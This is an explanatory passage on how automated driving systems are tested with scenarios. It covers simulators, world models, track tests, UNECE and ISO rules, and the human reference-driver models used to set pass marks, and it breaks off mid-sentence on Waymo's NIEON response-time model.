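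Generative models learn from recorded traffic to produce new traffic. Some, called world models, can also generate what the car's cameras would see. A tester can ask for a left turn behind a stopped truck at dusk without setting every parameter. The model may also produce movements that no tester would specify as a range of parameters, such as a cyclist who starts to cross, hesitates and turns back. Liu and colleagues suggest adding NVIDIA's world model, Cosmos, to tests like theirs. They think such models are promising but say that reproducing human driving over long periods is still hard. Rare events are especially hard because the recordings contain few examples of them. The share of the model's left turns that end in a crash can't be taken as an estimate of the share on the road unless somebody has checked the model's output against real traffic.

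Developers may also learn the variants in advance. O'Malley (2023), in *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, notes that a company could tune its system to a known set of tests and get a score that far overstates the system's competence. But if every company got different tests, nobody could compare the scores. O'Malley therefore proposes two sets, one that is the same for all systems with the same ODD and competencies, and one that is partly random so that developers cannot prepare for it. He also warns that two systems with slightly different software may fail in quite different scenarios. Hard variants found by searching for one version's failures may therefore be easy for the next.

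### The Michigan cut-in test

Liu and colleagues combine recorded traffic with a deliberate choice of hard cases. Their cut-in test, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the tested car, has only two parameters, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. These determine the whole case because the other car changes lanes at a constant speed along a smooth curve and does not react to the tested car.

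To find out which distances and speeds occur in traffic, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded driving. They then calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision in each possible case. If the tested car brakes immediately and steadily, the required braking is roughly a = Δv²/2d, where Δv is the speed at which it is closing on the other car and d is the gap. They sorted the cases into five risk levels by comparing the required braking with how hard human drivers had braked in cut-ins. The last column below uses the rough formula with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, and leaves out the time the other car takes to move across.

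| Risk level | Braking needed, in m/s² | Where this falls among human drivers | Gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | Gentlest 20% | More than 46 m |
| Low | 0.27–1.96 | Next 70% | 6.4–46 m |
| Medium | 1.96–4.41 | Next 9% | 2.8–6.4 m |
| High | 4.41–7.06 | Hardest 1% | 1.8–2.8 m |
| Infeasible | More than 7.06 | Beyond the limit | Less than 1.8 m |

The 36 test cases cover the low, medium and high risk levels, with the high level sampled most densely. If drivers brake about as hard as they need to, roughly 1% of real cut-ins are high-risk, so 36 random draws would have only a 30% chance of including any.

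Liu and colleagues space the cases by assuming that a system that passes one case will also pass cases with similar distances and speeds. They let each pass count for a neighbourhood with a radius of 1/δ, where δ is the risk of the case, so an easy case covers a wider area than a hard one. They then add cases until they reach a chosen level of confidence, here 95%, that a system that passes them all has the competency. For the cut-in test, they set the chance of a hidden failure inside a passed neighbourhood to zero, so the 95% is only as reliable as the assumption that similar cases have similar results. Software doesn't always behave that way. In another test, the same team found a fault that appeared only when two cars were in one particular relative position.

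The infeasible cases are missing because no amount of braking would prevent the crash. Any collision fails the competency, so a single infeasible case would fail every system. The cut-off of 7.06 m/s² is the limit of a tyre's grip on a dry road, although Liu and colleagues describe the infeasible cases as beyond the observed capabilities of human drivers. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.45, the limit would be about 4.4 m/s², and every high-risk case would become infeasible.

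Leaving these cases out hides several differences between systems. Suppose the tested car is closing at 6 metres per second on a car that cuts in 2 metres ahead. Avoiding a crash would take 9 m/s² of braking, so the case is infeasible. A system that braked at the limit would hit the other car at 2.8 metres per second instead of 6, with less than a quarter of the energy, but it would get no credit for this. A system might also avoid the crash by swerving into an empty lane, but the risk levels for cut-ins are based only on braking. And a good driver might have seen the cut-in coming and dropped back, but each case begins when the other car is already moving across.

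The test also omits trivial cases, because they require almost no response. A system that brakes hard for a car 60 metres ahead could cause a rear-end crash, but the test has no case at that distance and closing speed. The low-risk cases fill part of this gap, which is odd because Liu and colleagues themselves argue that automated vehicles often fail in routine driving.

They built their test of the unprotected left turn in much the same way. Its 91 cases differ only in the distance and speed of the oncoming car. A turning car can escape a collision by braking or by speeding up, so they calculated the risk of each and combined the two. No case has a truck blocking the view, a second oncoming car or rain. A system that passed all 91 would show that it can judge a gap to one visible car in good weather, which is a necessary but fairly small part of turning left.

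### Writing scenarios for a computer

Nobody can write thousands of variants by hand, so testers use scenario languages that software can read. Two of the main ones come from ASAM, a car-industry standards association. A description in OpenSCENARIO XML spells out step by step what each road user does. OpenSCENARIO DSL lets the tester state what must be true at certain moments and leave the exact movements open. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, place descriptions that leave movements open at a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical.

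Their example is an overtaking manoeuvre. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves into the lane to the left, gets 1 to 10 metres ahead, and finishes in the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front. The description takes about a dozen lines, and a huge number of manoeuvres satisfy it. For the left turn, a tester could state that the oncoming car is between 20 and 100 metres away when the tested car reaches the yield point, and that a truck is in the opposite turning lane.

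Some program then has to produce movements that fit the description. Bartocci and colleagues knew of no open-source software that did this, so they wrote RoadLogic, which they presented in March 2026. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the description into a chain of conditions that the vehicles must meet in order.
2. A logic solver finds a rough plan that meets them, on a grid in which each cell is one metre long and one lane wide.
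3. A motion planner turns the plan into smooth driving that a real car could manage.
4. A monitor compares the finished simulation with the original description, and RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan if they don't match.

Bartocci and colleagues tried RoadLogic on seven descriptions of following, overtaking, changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. It produced ten simulations of each, usually within minutes, and all 70 matched their descriptions. But the simulations of any one description were very similar, because the solver tended to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one. The researchers got much more variety when they drew the starting distances and other parameters at random from their ranges and generated 50 simulations of each description. However, some of these simulations did not match their descriptions and some runs timed out, especially for an overtaking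 manoeuvre in which the slower car had to keep its lane.

A tester should therefore consider how much the variants differ as well as how many there are. Bartocci and colleagues measured the overlap between two simulations by dividing the number of grid cells that vehicles occupied in both by the number they occupied in at least one. A value near 1 means the vehicles covered almost the same ground. The measure is crude, since two left turns along the same path at very different speeds would look identical.

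RoadLogic's task is also easier than testing a finished product, because its planner drives every vehicle and can steer them all towards the required positions. A tester cannot steer the system under test, which may not overtake at all.

### What ISO 34505 requires of a test case

In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), which covers turning scenarios into test cases for systems at Level 3 and above. It is probably the China-led standard that Xinhua's *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released* (2025) reported that July. ISO 34505 does not prescribe any one way of choosing variants. The sources it lists for scenarios include crash databases, recorded traffic, experience from development and systematic variation of parameters.

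Under the standard, a concrete left turn, with all its speeds and distances, is a scenario but not yet a test case. To make it a test case, the tester adds an identifier, the test's objective, the steps for running it, the platform (such as a simulator or a track) and the expected result, used to judge whether the system passed. The tester must be able to run the scenario, and its format must be precise enough to check for errors. ISO gives OpenSCENARIO XML as an example of such a format.

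Before running anything, the tester selects scenarios, ranks them and trims the set. The criteria for evaluating them include these three:

- Exposure is how probable the scenario is in real driving. The probability of any one concrete scenario is zero, because a speed of exactly 50 km/h never occurs, so the tester has to estimate exposure for a range of values.
- Criticality is how dangerous the scenario is likely to be. A tester might calculate it from the expected time to collision and the relative speed at impact.
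- Complexity rises with the number of factors that can vary, such as other road users, weather and roadworks.

These criteria can conflict. A left turn in front of a distant car has high exposure and low criticality, while a left turn in front of a driver running a red light has low exposure and high criticality. Ranking by exposure alone produces a test set similar to a random sample of traffic, while ranking by criticality alone produces one closer to the Michigan cases.

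Under the standard, the tester also compares the test case as written with what actually happened in the run, which would reveal, for example, that an oncoming car never set off. Simulated tests also need a check that the simulation itself was valid. The tester then evaluates how much of the range of relevant situations the completed tests covered, although the standard only makes recommendations about this. A company can depart from a requirement and still claim compliance if it explains how it met the objective another way.

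## Choosing a simulator and checking it

Simulators can test different things even when they run the same left turn. Some give the self-driving software a list of the objects around the car, while others give it simulated camera images and lidar returns, from which it has to detect the objects itself. The oncoming car may repeat a recorded movement or respond to the tested car. The tester has to choose the type of input and how the oncoming car behaves before the first run, and then check how closely the simulator matches reality.

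### What the system receives

Object-level simulation skips perception. The simulator gives the planning software the other car's distance and speed, such as 60 metres ahead and approaching at 50 km/h, and the software decides whether to turn. Because the computer doesn't have to draw the scene, runs are fast and cheap enough for a company to test hundreds of thousands of variants. This is a good way to check whether the system accepts gaps that are too small.

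But a perfect list makes the task too easy. Real perception software misses objects, misplaces them and reports them late. Testers can add delays and errors to the list, but they need real data to know which errors to add. Random errors are a poor substitute because real ones tend to come in runs. For example, low sun may hide a car for two seconds. An end-to-end network doesn't take a list of objects as input, so it needs a different kind of simulation.

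Sensor-level simulation generates artificial camera, lidar and sometimes radar data and runs the whole driving software on it. Some simulators calculate the data from three-dimensional models and the physics of light. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London divides this work into the environment (weather and lighting), the scene (objects and their materials) and the sensor. London is an engineer at rFpro, which sells such a simulator. Other simulators start from recorded drives. Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company, reconstructs the shape, appearance and materials of real objects from lidar and camera recordings and reuses them in new scenes.

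In *Simulator realism* (2025), Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, calls a simulator realistic if the system drives in it as it would in the same real situation. How the system responds to the images matters more than whether they look right to a person. An image can look real to a person and still contain a faint pattern that makes a neural network detect a pedestrian who isn't there. A plain-looking image may be good enough if the network responds to it as it would to a photograph.

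A company can combine the two kinds of simulator by running all its variants at object level and repeating the close calls with sensor data. It should also repeat a random sample of the easy variants with sensor data. A left turn with a large gap is easy for the planning software, but the perception software may still fail to detect the oncoming car.

### How the other road users behave

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. This has the great advantage that the movements are real, but they were responses to a different drive.

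Suppose a company has recorded one of its cars turning left in front of an oncoming van, which was 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h when the turn began. The van's driver took a second to react, braked at 4.5 m/s² and stopped nearly 5 metres short of the car's path. The junction was clear five seconds after the turn began, and she drove on. The company now replays the recording with two new versions of its software.

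Version A starts to turn at the same moment as the recorded car, but stops halfway for a pedestrian on the crosswalk. After five seconds it is still blocking the van's lane. The replayed van sets off at its recorded time and hits the side of Version A. A real van driver would have waited, so this is a false failure.

Version B waits one second longer and then turns, with the van 26 metres away and still travelling at 50 km/h. The replay gives this bad decision a false pass, because the recorded van begins to brake at that moment and stops short again. On a real street, the van's driver would have had no reason to brake until version B moved, and would then have needed a second to react. By then the van would have been 12 metres away. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 7.9 m/s², which is more than the 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues take as the limit of grip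 on a dry road. Even braking as hard as possible, she would have hit the car at about 16 km/h.

A tester can catch many such cases by measuring how far the tested car has departed from the recorded one, in distance and time, and discarding the result once the gap is large enough that it could have changed someone's behaviour. Log replay works best for short scenes in which the tested car stays close to the recording, or in which the others could hardly have reacted anyway. The Michigan cut-in test also uses a fixed movement, but this does little harm because a driver cutting in is mostly looking ahead and the whole case lasts a few seconds.

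Fixed movements also limit which situations a tester can build. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*, tried to reproduce 18 of NHTSA's vehicle-to-vehicle pre-crash scenarios. They could effectively express only four with predefined paths, whether recorded or drawn by hand. Lane changes and crossing paths were especially impractical because their timing depends on what the tested car does.

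The alternative is reactive agents, simulated road users that respond to the tested vehicle. Queiroz and colleagues built theirs in layers. A tree of rules picks a manoeuvre, such as cutting in ahead of the tested car, and a planner turns it into a path that a real vehicle could follow, given the road and the traffic. These agents could perform all 18 scenarios except one variant of one scenario.

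To check how realistic the agents were, Queiroz and colleagues put them in the same conditions as vehicles recorded at a busy city junction. The simulated vehicles were on average 1.24 metres from where the real ones had been at the same moment, and less than 55 centimetres away in the best quarter of the scenarios. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the test. If the 1.24-metre error were entirely along the direction of travel, a van at 50 km/h would arrive 0.09 seconds early or late, which hardly affects a left turn. The same error sideways could decide whether a car hits a cyclist.

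Reactive agents can also produce false passes if they drive too well. If an agent that reacts in 0.2 seconds replaces the van's driver, it can stop for version B by braking at 4.1 m/s², less than the real driver used in the recording. Queiroz and colleagues point out that designers of traffic models usually want simulated vehicles that don't collide. Models that learn from recordings also have few examples of mistakes to learn from. An agent may also slow down so early that the close encounter never happens. The tester therefore has to check the agents' reaction times, braking and errors against those of real drivers. The Michigan team went further and compared crash rates in its simulated traffic with real crash rates.

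### Learned world models

A simulator that builds its images from recordings has a problem similar to log replay's. The cameras recorded the street from one path, so if the tested car takes another, the simulator needs views that no camera took. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a huge number of small coloured blobs that the computer can redraw from a new angle. According to Waymo (2026), such reconstructions visibly break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original.

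Waymo's answer is a world model, which generates the missing views. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- They can give it driving inputs, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it yielded.
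- They can change the layout of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as fog, night or an elephant in the road.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's own sensors would have produced in the same place. Waymo built a more efficient variant for long scenes, which are harder to simulate because quality tends to drift as the simulation goes on.

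The training on general video helps the model simulate rare events. A fleet's recordings alone would give it few, if any, examples of a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac, both of which Waymo shows in simulation. But the model fills gaps with plausible detail, and nobody can compare its tornado with what Waymo's lidar would have recorded in a real one. Waymo calls the results highly realistic but has not published a measurement, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The British company Wayve has also built a world model for driving, called GAIA, as NVIDIA has with Cosmos.

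For a competency test, the tester also needs to know the exact position of everything in the generated scene. Otherwise, nobody can calculate whether the car hit the pedestrian or missed her by 20 centimetres. World models are easier to trust for generating situations that might reveal a failure than for calculating a pass rate. Engineers can then investigate those situations by other means.

### Putting a number on realism

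Waabi has published such a number for its simulator, Waabi World. The company takes a real drive and builds a digital twin of it, a copy that includes the other vehicles, the weather, the light and the road surface. It starts the simulator from a moment in the drive and lets the same release of the software take over. As Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes it, the company in effect rewinds the recording, freezes it and presses play in the simulator. The simulated truck then drives for some tens of seconds, with other road users reacting to it, and Waabi compares its path with that of the real truck. The score is

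Realism = (1 − average relative distance between the two paths) × 100.

Waabi World scored 99.7% across what Urtasun calls extensive paired tests. Her five examples scored between 99.0% and 99.8%. In one, the truck changes lanes to give room to a vehicle on the shoulder, and in another it takes an exit ramp. The other three involve merging traffic or a slow truck ahead.

The score is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary motorway driving, which is more than most companies have published. But Urtasun goes too far in calling it irrefutable evidence that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving. If the distance is relative to how far the truck travelled, a truck that covers 550 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.7 metres off on average and still score 99.7%. An error of that size is trivial along the lane, but sideways it would put a truck 2.6 metres wide well over the line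 of a lane 3.7 metres wide. An average can also hide a short, large error at the moment that matters most. Urtasun does not report the number of paired runs, and none of her five examples is an emergency.

The method of pairing runs is better than the score. Other researchers have compared totals, such as how often the system brakes hard in simulation and on the road, but Urtasun objects that totals can agree for the wrong reasons. The simulated system might brake hard because it detects pedestrians who aren't there in crowded scenes, while the real one does so because it mistakes scraps of tyre on a motorway for hazards. The two rates could be identical, and engineers who relied on the simulator would fix the wrong fault. Paired runs would show the mismatch.

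### How to validate a simulator

A team can pair real and simulated runs in this way with any simulator. In *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, the testing alliance IAMTS recommends validating simulations against physical baselines. For the left turn, a team might drive the real car on a track towards an approaching dummy vehicle, vary the dummy's speed and distance, and repeat each run a few times. The repeats show how much the real car's behaviour varies under the same conditions. If its turn starts anywhere within a 0.3-second window, the team can't expect the simulator to match the start time more closely than that.

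The team then recreates every run in the simulator and compares the paths, when the car begins to move or brake, the smallest distance to the other vehicle, and whether the run ended in a pass. It should look at passes and failures separately. Suppose the real car fails 10 of 200 runs. A simulator in which the car never fails would match the real result 95% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every failure. Above all, the team should track how many real failures become passes in the simulator. Small samples prove little. Even if 30 paired runs all match, the true mismatch rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

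Next, the team records the range of conditions in which the simulator matches the real runs. Runs on a dry track at 30 to 50 km/h support simulated tests on dry roads at those speeds, but not tests at 70 km/h in the rain. The main difficulty in validating a simulator is that testers want it most for dangerous cases, which have the fewest real runs to compare it with.

Checking the parts separately can extend the range a little. For example, a team can measure tyre grip at speeds at which it would never stage a near-collision. London reports that rFpro checked its models of light, fog and cloud against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiments, and that it documents the range of conditions in which each part is valid. However, accurate parts don't guarantee an accurate simulation. Urtasun warns that small deviations in sensor data, computing delays, vehicle motion and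 the behaviour of other road users can compound until the simulated vehicle behaves quite differently from the real one.

The team has to repeat the comparison after any change that might affect it, such as a new camera, different brakes, or an update to the simulator or the driving software. Software updates matter because a new perception network may be sensitive to a flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old one. The easiest approach is to store a set of paired real and simulated runs and repeat the simulated ones with each release. Where the new software drives differently from the old, the team also needs new real runs.

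### Credibility under the United Nations rules

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries use, approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. Here, a simulation is credible if it deserves trust for a stated purpose, so the same simulator may be credible for motorway lane changes but not for pedestrians at night.

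The idea comes from earlier UN guidance known as NATM, short for New Assessment/Test Method. Under that guidance, virtual tests can support a claim of safety only if the simulations are credible, as Siemens explains. An assessor considers five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and what risks come with relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** whether the data and algorithms behind it are sound.
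- **Usability:** what training its users need, and how well the company manages its use.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the system under test and that system's operational design domain.

Accuracy is only one part of the assessment, because a simulator that matches every track run can still give wrong results if an untrained engineer enters dry-road friction for a wet road.

London, writing before the June vote, reports that the draft global regulation would require manufacturers to document their chain of simulation tools (the toolchain), including its scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They would also have to estimate numerical errors, which arise because a computer calculates movement in small steps, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. An amendment of 10 June, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), added a paragraph requiring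 a documented scope and limitations for each toolchain. For the left turn, a manufacturer might state that its simulator is valid for a single oncoming car at 30 to 60 km/h, in dry daylight, at junctions without trams. An assessor could then reject simulated results outside those limits.

The draft set no minimum level of accuracy for a simulation but required its quality to be in proportion to the risk. London suggests that regulators avoided a threshold because accuracy depends so heavily on how a user configures the simulator. This fits the general design of the rules. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A fixed threshold could well have done harm, since a path error of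 half a metre may not matter in one test but invalidate another. Without one, though, two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same simulator. An industry group at the standards association ASAM, of which rFpro is a member, is trying to develop common measures of simulation quality.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the test-software company Foretellix, quotes a passage from the new UN Regulation No. 185 under which assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Assessors may also want to run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A proposal explaining the draft, listed by UNECE, would let them run these tests in simulation too, provided the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

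### What to test on a track

Test tracks have well-established procedures for testing driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's engineers tried some of the hardest ones on their driverless car. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that the car never touched a dummy, but that most of the tests did not work as intended.

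One test from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, checks whether a car brakes in time when a child-sized dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. But Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before it went behind the parked cars, so the car slowed down early. In a similar test with a cyclist dummy, the sensors detected it over, between and underneath the parked vehicles, so the engineers added more and taller vehicles and blocked the space under them. They also had to cover the signs on the track and delete a junction and its stop sign from the car's digital map, because the car was slowing down for those too.

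After these changes the car still avoided the child dummy at test speeds of up to 60 km/h. This shows that the car can brake hard for a child it could not have seen earlier, while the original test shows that it often doesn't need to, which is arguably the better skill. Schnelle and colleagues warn that a company could create false confidence by claiming to have passed the unchanged tests, because the emergency those tests were written for never happened. But the changed test has a weakness too, because the engineers edited the map to make the car go faster than it otherwise would, and another company could edit its map to make a test easier.

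The result also matters for the choice of simulator. In an object-level test, a tester might mark the child as invisible until she clears the parked cars. The real lidar saw past them, so the simulation would have understated what the car can see. With a lower sensor or a van parked closer, the simulation could instead overstate it. Testers need real hardware, or a sensor-level simulator checked against it, to establish what the car can see.

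Tracks have physical limits too. In a cut-in test, Schnelle and colleagues reduced the gap from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3, but they couldn't make the dummy car brake harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) without damaging the wheels of the robotic platform carrying it. They also calculated the worst injuries each test could cause if the tested car did not react. Even after the changes, none of the car-to-car tests carried a high probability of severe injury, so the track could not reproduce the car-to-car crashes that matter most. The cyclist tests could reach that severity. A software update may also change the car's behaviour, and the crew would then have to set everything up again.

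Schnelle and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, conclude that track tests are far from sufficient and favour simulation and road testing. That conclusion suits a company with a large simulator that outsiders can't inspect, and a public track test has the merit that anyone can watch it. They don't list tests that do belong on a track, but the difficulties they met suggest a division like this:

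| What the tester wants to know | Where to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly the car stops on a given surface | Track | Tyres, brakes and computing delays are real |
| What the sensors detect around parked vehicles | Track, then simulation | Real sight lines can correct the simulated ones |
| Whether the simulator matches reality | Track and road | The comparison needs real runs |
| At what speed and distance the car misjudges a gap | Simulation | The answer may take thousands of variants |
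| How the car copes with a severe crash threat from another car | Simulation | Dummy vehicles can't move violently enough |
| How the car negotiates with several drivers at once | Simulation and road | Dummies don't respond as drivers do |

Some tests combine a track with a simulator. In Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a real truck drives on a track while a computer alters the data from its cameras and lidar to add simulated road users. The truck brakes or swerves for a simulated car. Its tyres, brakes and onboard computer are real, and a failure hurts nobody. The sensor data is still partly artificial, so Waabi has to validate that part of the test as it would in a full simulation.

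## Setting the pass mark

A simulator records what happened in a run, for example that the car braked late and stopped half a metre short of a van, but the tester has to decide whether this is a pass. The obvious rule is to pass any run in which the car hits nothing. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated scenario tests centre on avoiding collisions.

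This rule is too harsh in some runs. The Michigan test leaves out infeasible cut-ins, where no amount of braking would prevent a crash. A collision in one of these does not in itself show bad driving.

In other runs the rule is too lenient. A car that stops at the junction and stays there will pass a left-turn test without turning. A car that brakes hard for every pedestrian on the pavement will also pass, even if it would cause rear-end crashes in real traffic. Shinde and colleagues therefore judge each competency on comfort and efficiency as well as safety and compliance. Efficiency includes finishing the trip without needless stops. They treat harsh braking as a warning sign even when nobody is hurt, because it often indicates a situation the system handles badly.

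The rule also ignores near misses, so a car that misses a cyclist by two centimetres gets the same result as one that misses by two metres.

### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

Testers grade near misses with surrogate safety measures, which they calculate from the positions and speeds of the road users. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 60 km/h (v = 16.7 m/s) when a car in the next lane, travelling at 30 km/h (v_L = 8.3 m/s), starts to cut in. The gap d between them is 16 metres. Treating the other car as if it were already in the lane gives these values:

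| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | d / (v − v_L) | 1.9 s | Tailgating: at equal speeds it is infinite, however small the gap |
| Headway | d / v | 0.96 s | How fast the gap is closing |
| Required deceleration | (v − v_L)² / 2d | 2.2 m/s² | The time a driver or system needs to react |

This cut-in requires only fairly gentle braking, at 2.2 m/s², if the car brakes immediately. After one second without braking, the gap would be down to 7.7 metres and the required deceleration would have risen to 4.5 m/s².

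A safety envelope is the space around a vehicle that should stay clear, and a violation occurs when another road user is inside it. The tester has to choose a formula for its size. UNECE Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a car's minimum following distance as its speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the distance is 26.7 metres, so a car that cuts in 16 metres ahead causes a violation even though the tested car did nothing wrong. The regulation therefore requires the system to restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. If a tester counted every violation as a failure, the system would fail some tests because of other people's driving.

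SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (J3237, issued August 2025) standardises measures of this kind. For each metric, it gives a definition, a classification, example uses and any research linking the metric to safety. It covers only the driving task, not the fallback to a minimal risk condition.

J3237 also sets no thresholds for its metrics. Testers have to choose their own until regulators, industry or researchers settle them, so two testers could both use J3237 and reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

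According to Shinde and colleagues, J3237 sorts its metrics by the data they require. Anyone can compute black-box metrics without data from the system. Grey-box metrics require data on the system's status, and white-box metrics require its full internal data. For a lane change, Shinde and colleagues use three black-box metrics that a regulator could compute with a good overhead camera: lane departures, overly aggressive acceleration and safety envelope violations.

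The American industry group AVSC has tried to supply the missing thresholds. AVSC (2021) recommended metrics to help manufacturers decide whether to deploy driverless fleets, and AVSC (2023) proposed basing thresholds on human driving. The tester would compare the system's behaviour on the road with that of human drivers and assess how similar and how predictable it is. This should catch a robotaxi that brakes where no human driver would. But if the drivers in the sample drive badly, the thresholds will allow the same bad driving. For example, if most drivers on a motorway follow one second behind the car in front, a system that tailgates will look normal.

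### The driver models in UN Regulation No. 157

Another approach is to put a simulated human driver into the same scenario and require the system to avoid the crash if this reference driver does. Regulation No. 157 describes the reference driver as "competent and careful" and gives two models of one as guidance on which crashes are preventable. It calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "fixed-delay driver" and "anticipating driver" are easier to remember.

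| | Fixed-delay driver (model 1) | Anticipating driver (model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react to a cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car is on course to enter the driver's path, and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Time to collision is below 2 s | None |
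| Braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close |

If the other car in the cut-in above moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the gap is 16 metres when that car leaves the 0.375-metre zone. The fixed-delay driver starts to brake 1.15 seconds later, with 6.4 metres left. Braking reaches full strength after another 0.6 seconds, when the gap is 1.9 metres and still closing at 22 km/h. The cars collide at a relative speed of about 10 km/h. Under this model the crash counts as unpreventable, although the driver would have avoided it if the gap had been 17 metres instead of 16.

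The anticipating driver reacts as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, when the gap is still 19 metres. With cars and lanes of ordinary size, the other car needs 1.6 seconds to move into the driver's path, and the driver needs over 3 seconds to get past it. The two are therefore on course to collide. The model then compares the gap with a safe distance:

d_safe = vτ + v²/2b − v_L²/2b_L + d₁

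Here τ is the 0.75-second reaction time, b is comfortable braking of 4 m/s², b_L is the 7 m/s² at which the other car might suddenly brake, and d₁ is a 2-metre margin. The required gap is therefore 44 metres. The actual gap is only 19 metres, so the driver brakes 0.75 seconds after the sideways movement began, almost 0.8 seconds before the fixed-delay driver would. Even if the braking never exceeded 4 m/s², the gap would stop closing with nearly 3 metres left, so the same crash is preventable under this model.

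The regulation also has a binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the crash if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and

time to collision > (v − v_L) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment its front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. In effect, the rule assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. In the example the threshold is 1.04 seconds. If the wheel reaches that point 0.7 seconds after the car left the zone, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, so the system must avoid a crash that the fixed-delay driver could not. The two can coexist, because the regulation expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. But a company that relied on the fixed-delay driver alone would set its pass mark too low.

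### Checking the models against real drivers

A model that sets the pass mark for a machine should at least drive like the people it represents. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested whether such models do so in 38 real cut-ins. The cut-ins came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. All 38 were near-crashes in which the driver braked and just avoided a collision.

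The researchers reconstructed each event from video and radar, then removed the driver's braking so the car continued at a constant speed. This led to a crash in 24 of the 38 events. They then used each of the regulation's models to control the brakes.

| | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
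| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The fixed-delay driver model crashed in three of the 24 events where braking mattered, though real drivers had avoided crashing in all of them. In each of the three, the other car had moved across quickly. Real drivers tend to respond faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model always waits 1.15 seconds. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model seems neither competent nor careful.

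The anticipating driver model may be too careful. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. That could make the pass mark unfairly strict. Suppose a car wobbles in its lane and suddenly cuts in two seconds later. The model avoids the crash because it has been slowing down since the wobble, so the crash would count as preventable under the regulation. A good human driver would have ignored the wobble and might have been hit.

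The comparison slightly favours the humans because the researchers picked only events in which the human had succeeded. This can't have had much effect, since only three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. They also left out events with distracted drivers, which suits a test of careful driving. More seriously, they excluded drivers who steered away, and 38 events of one type are weak evidence of how the models perform when a car ahead brakes or leaves the lane. Still, the fixed-delay model's result is enough to rule it out as the only standard for cut-ins.

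### Waymo's attentive driver

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that Waymo was already comparing its system with a simulated human. The company's later model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk or drowsy and is always looking at the hazard. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

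NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger develops. Waymo fitted a straight line to data on real drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

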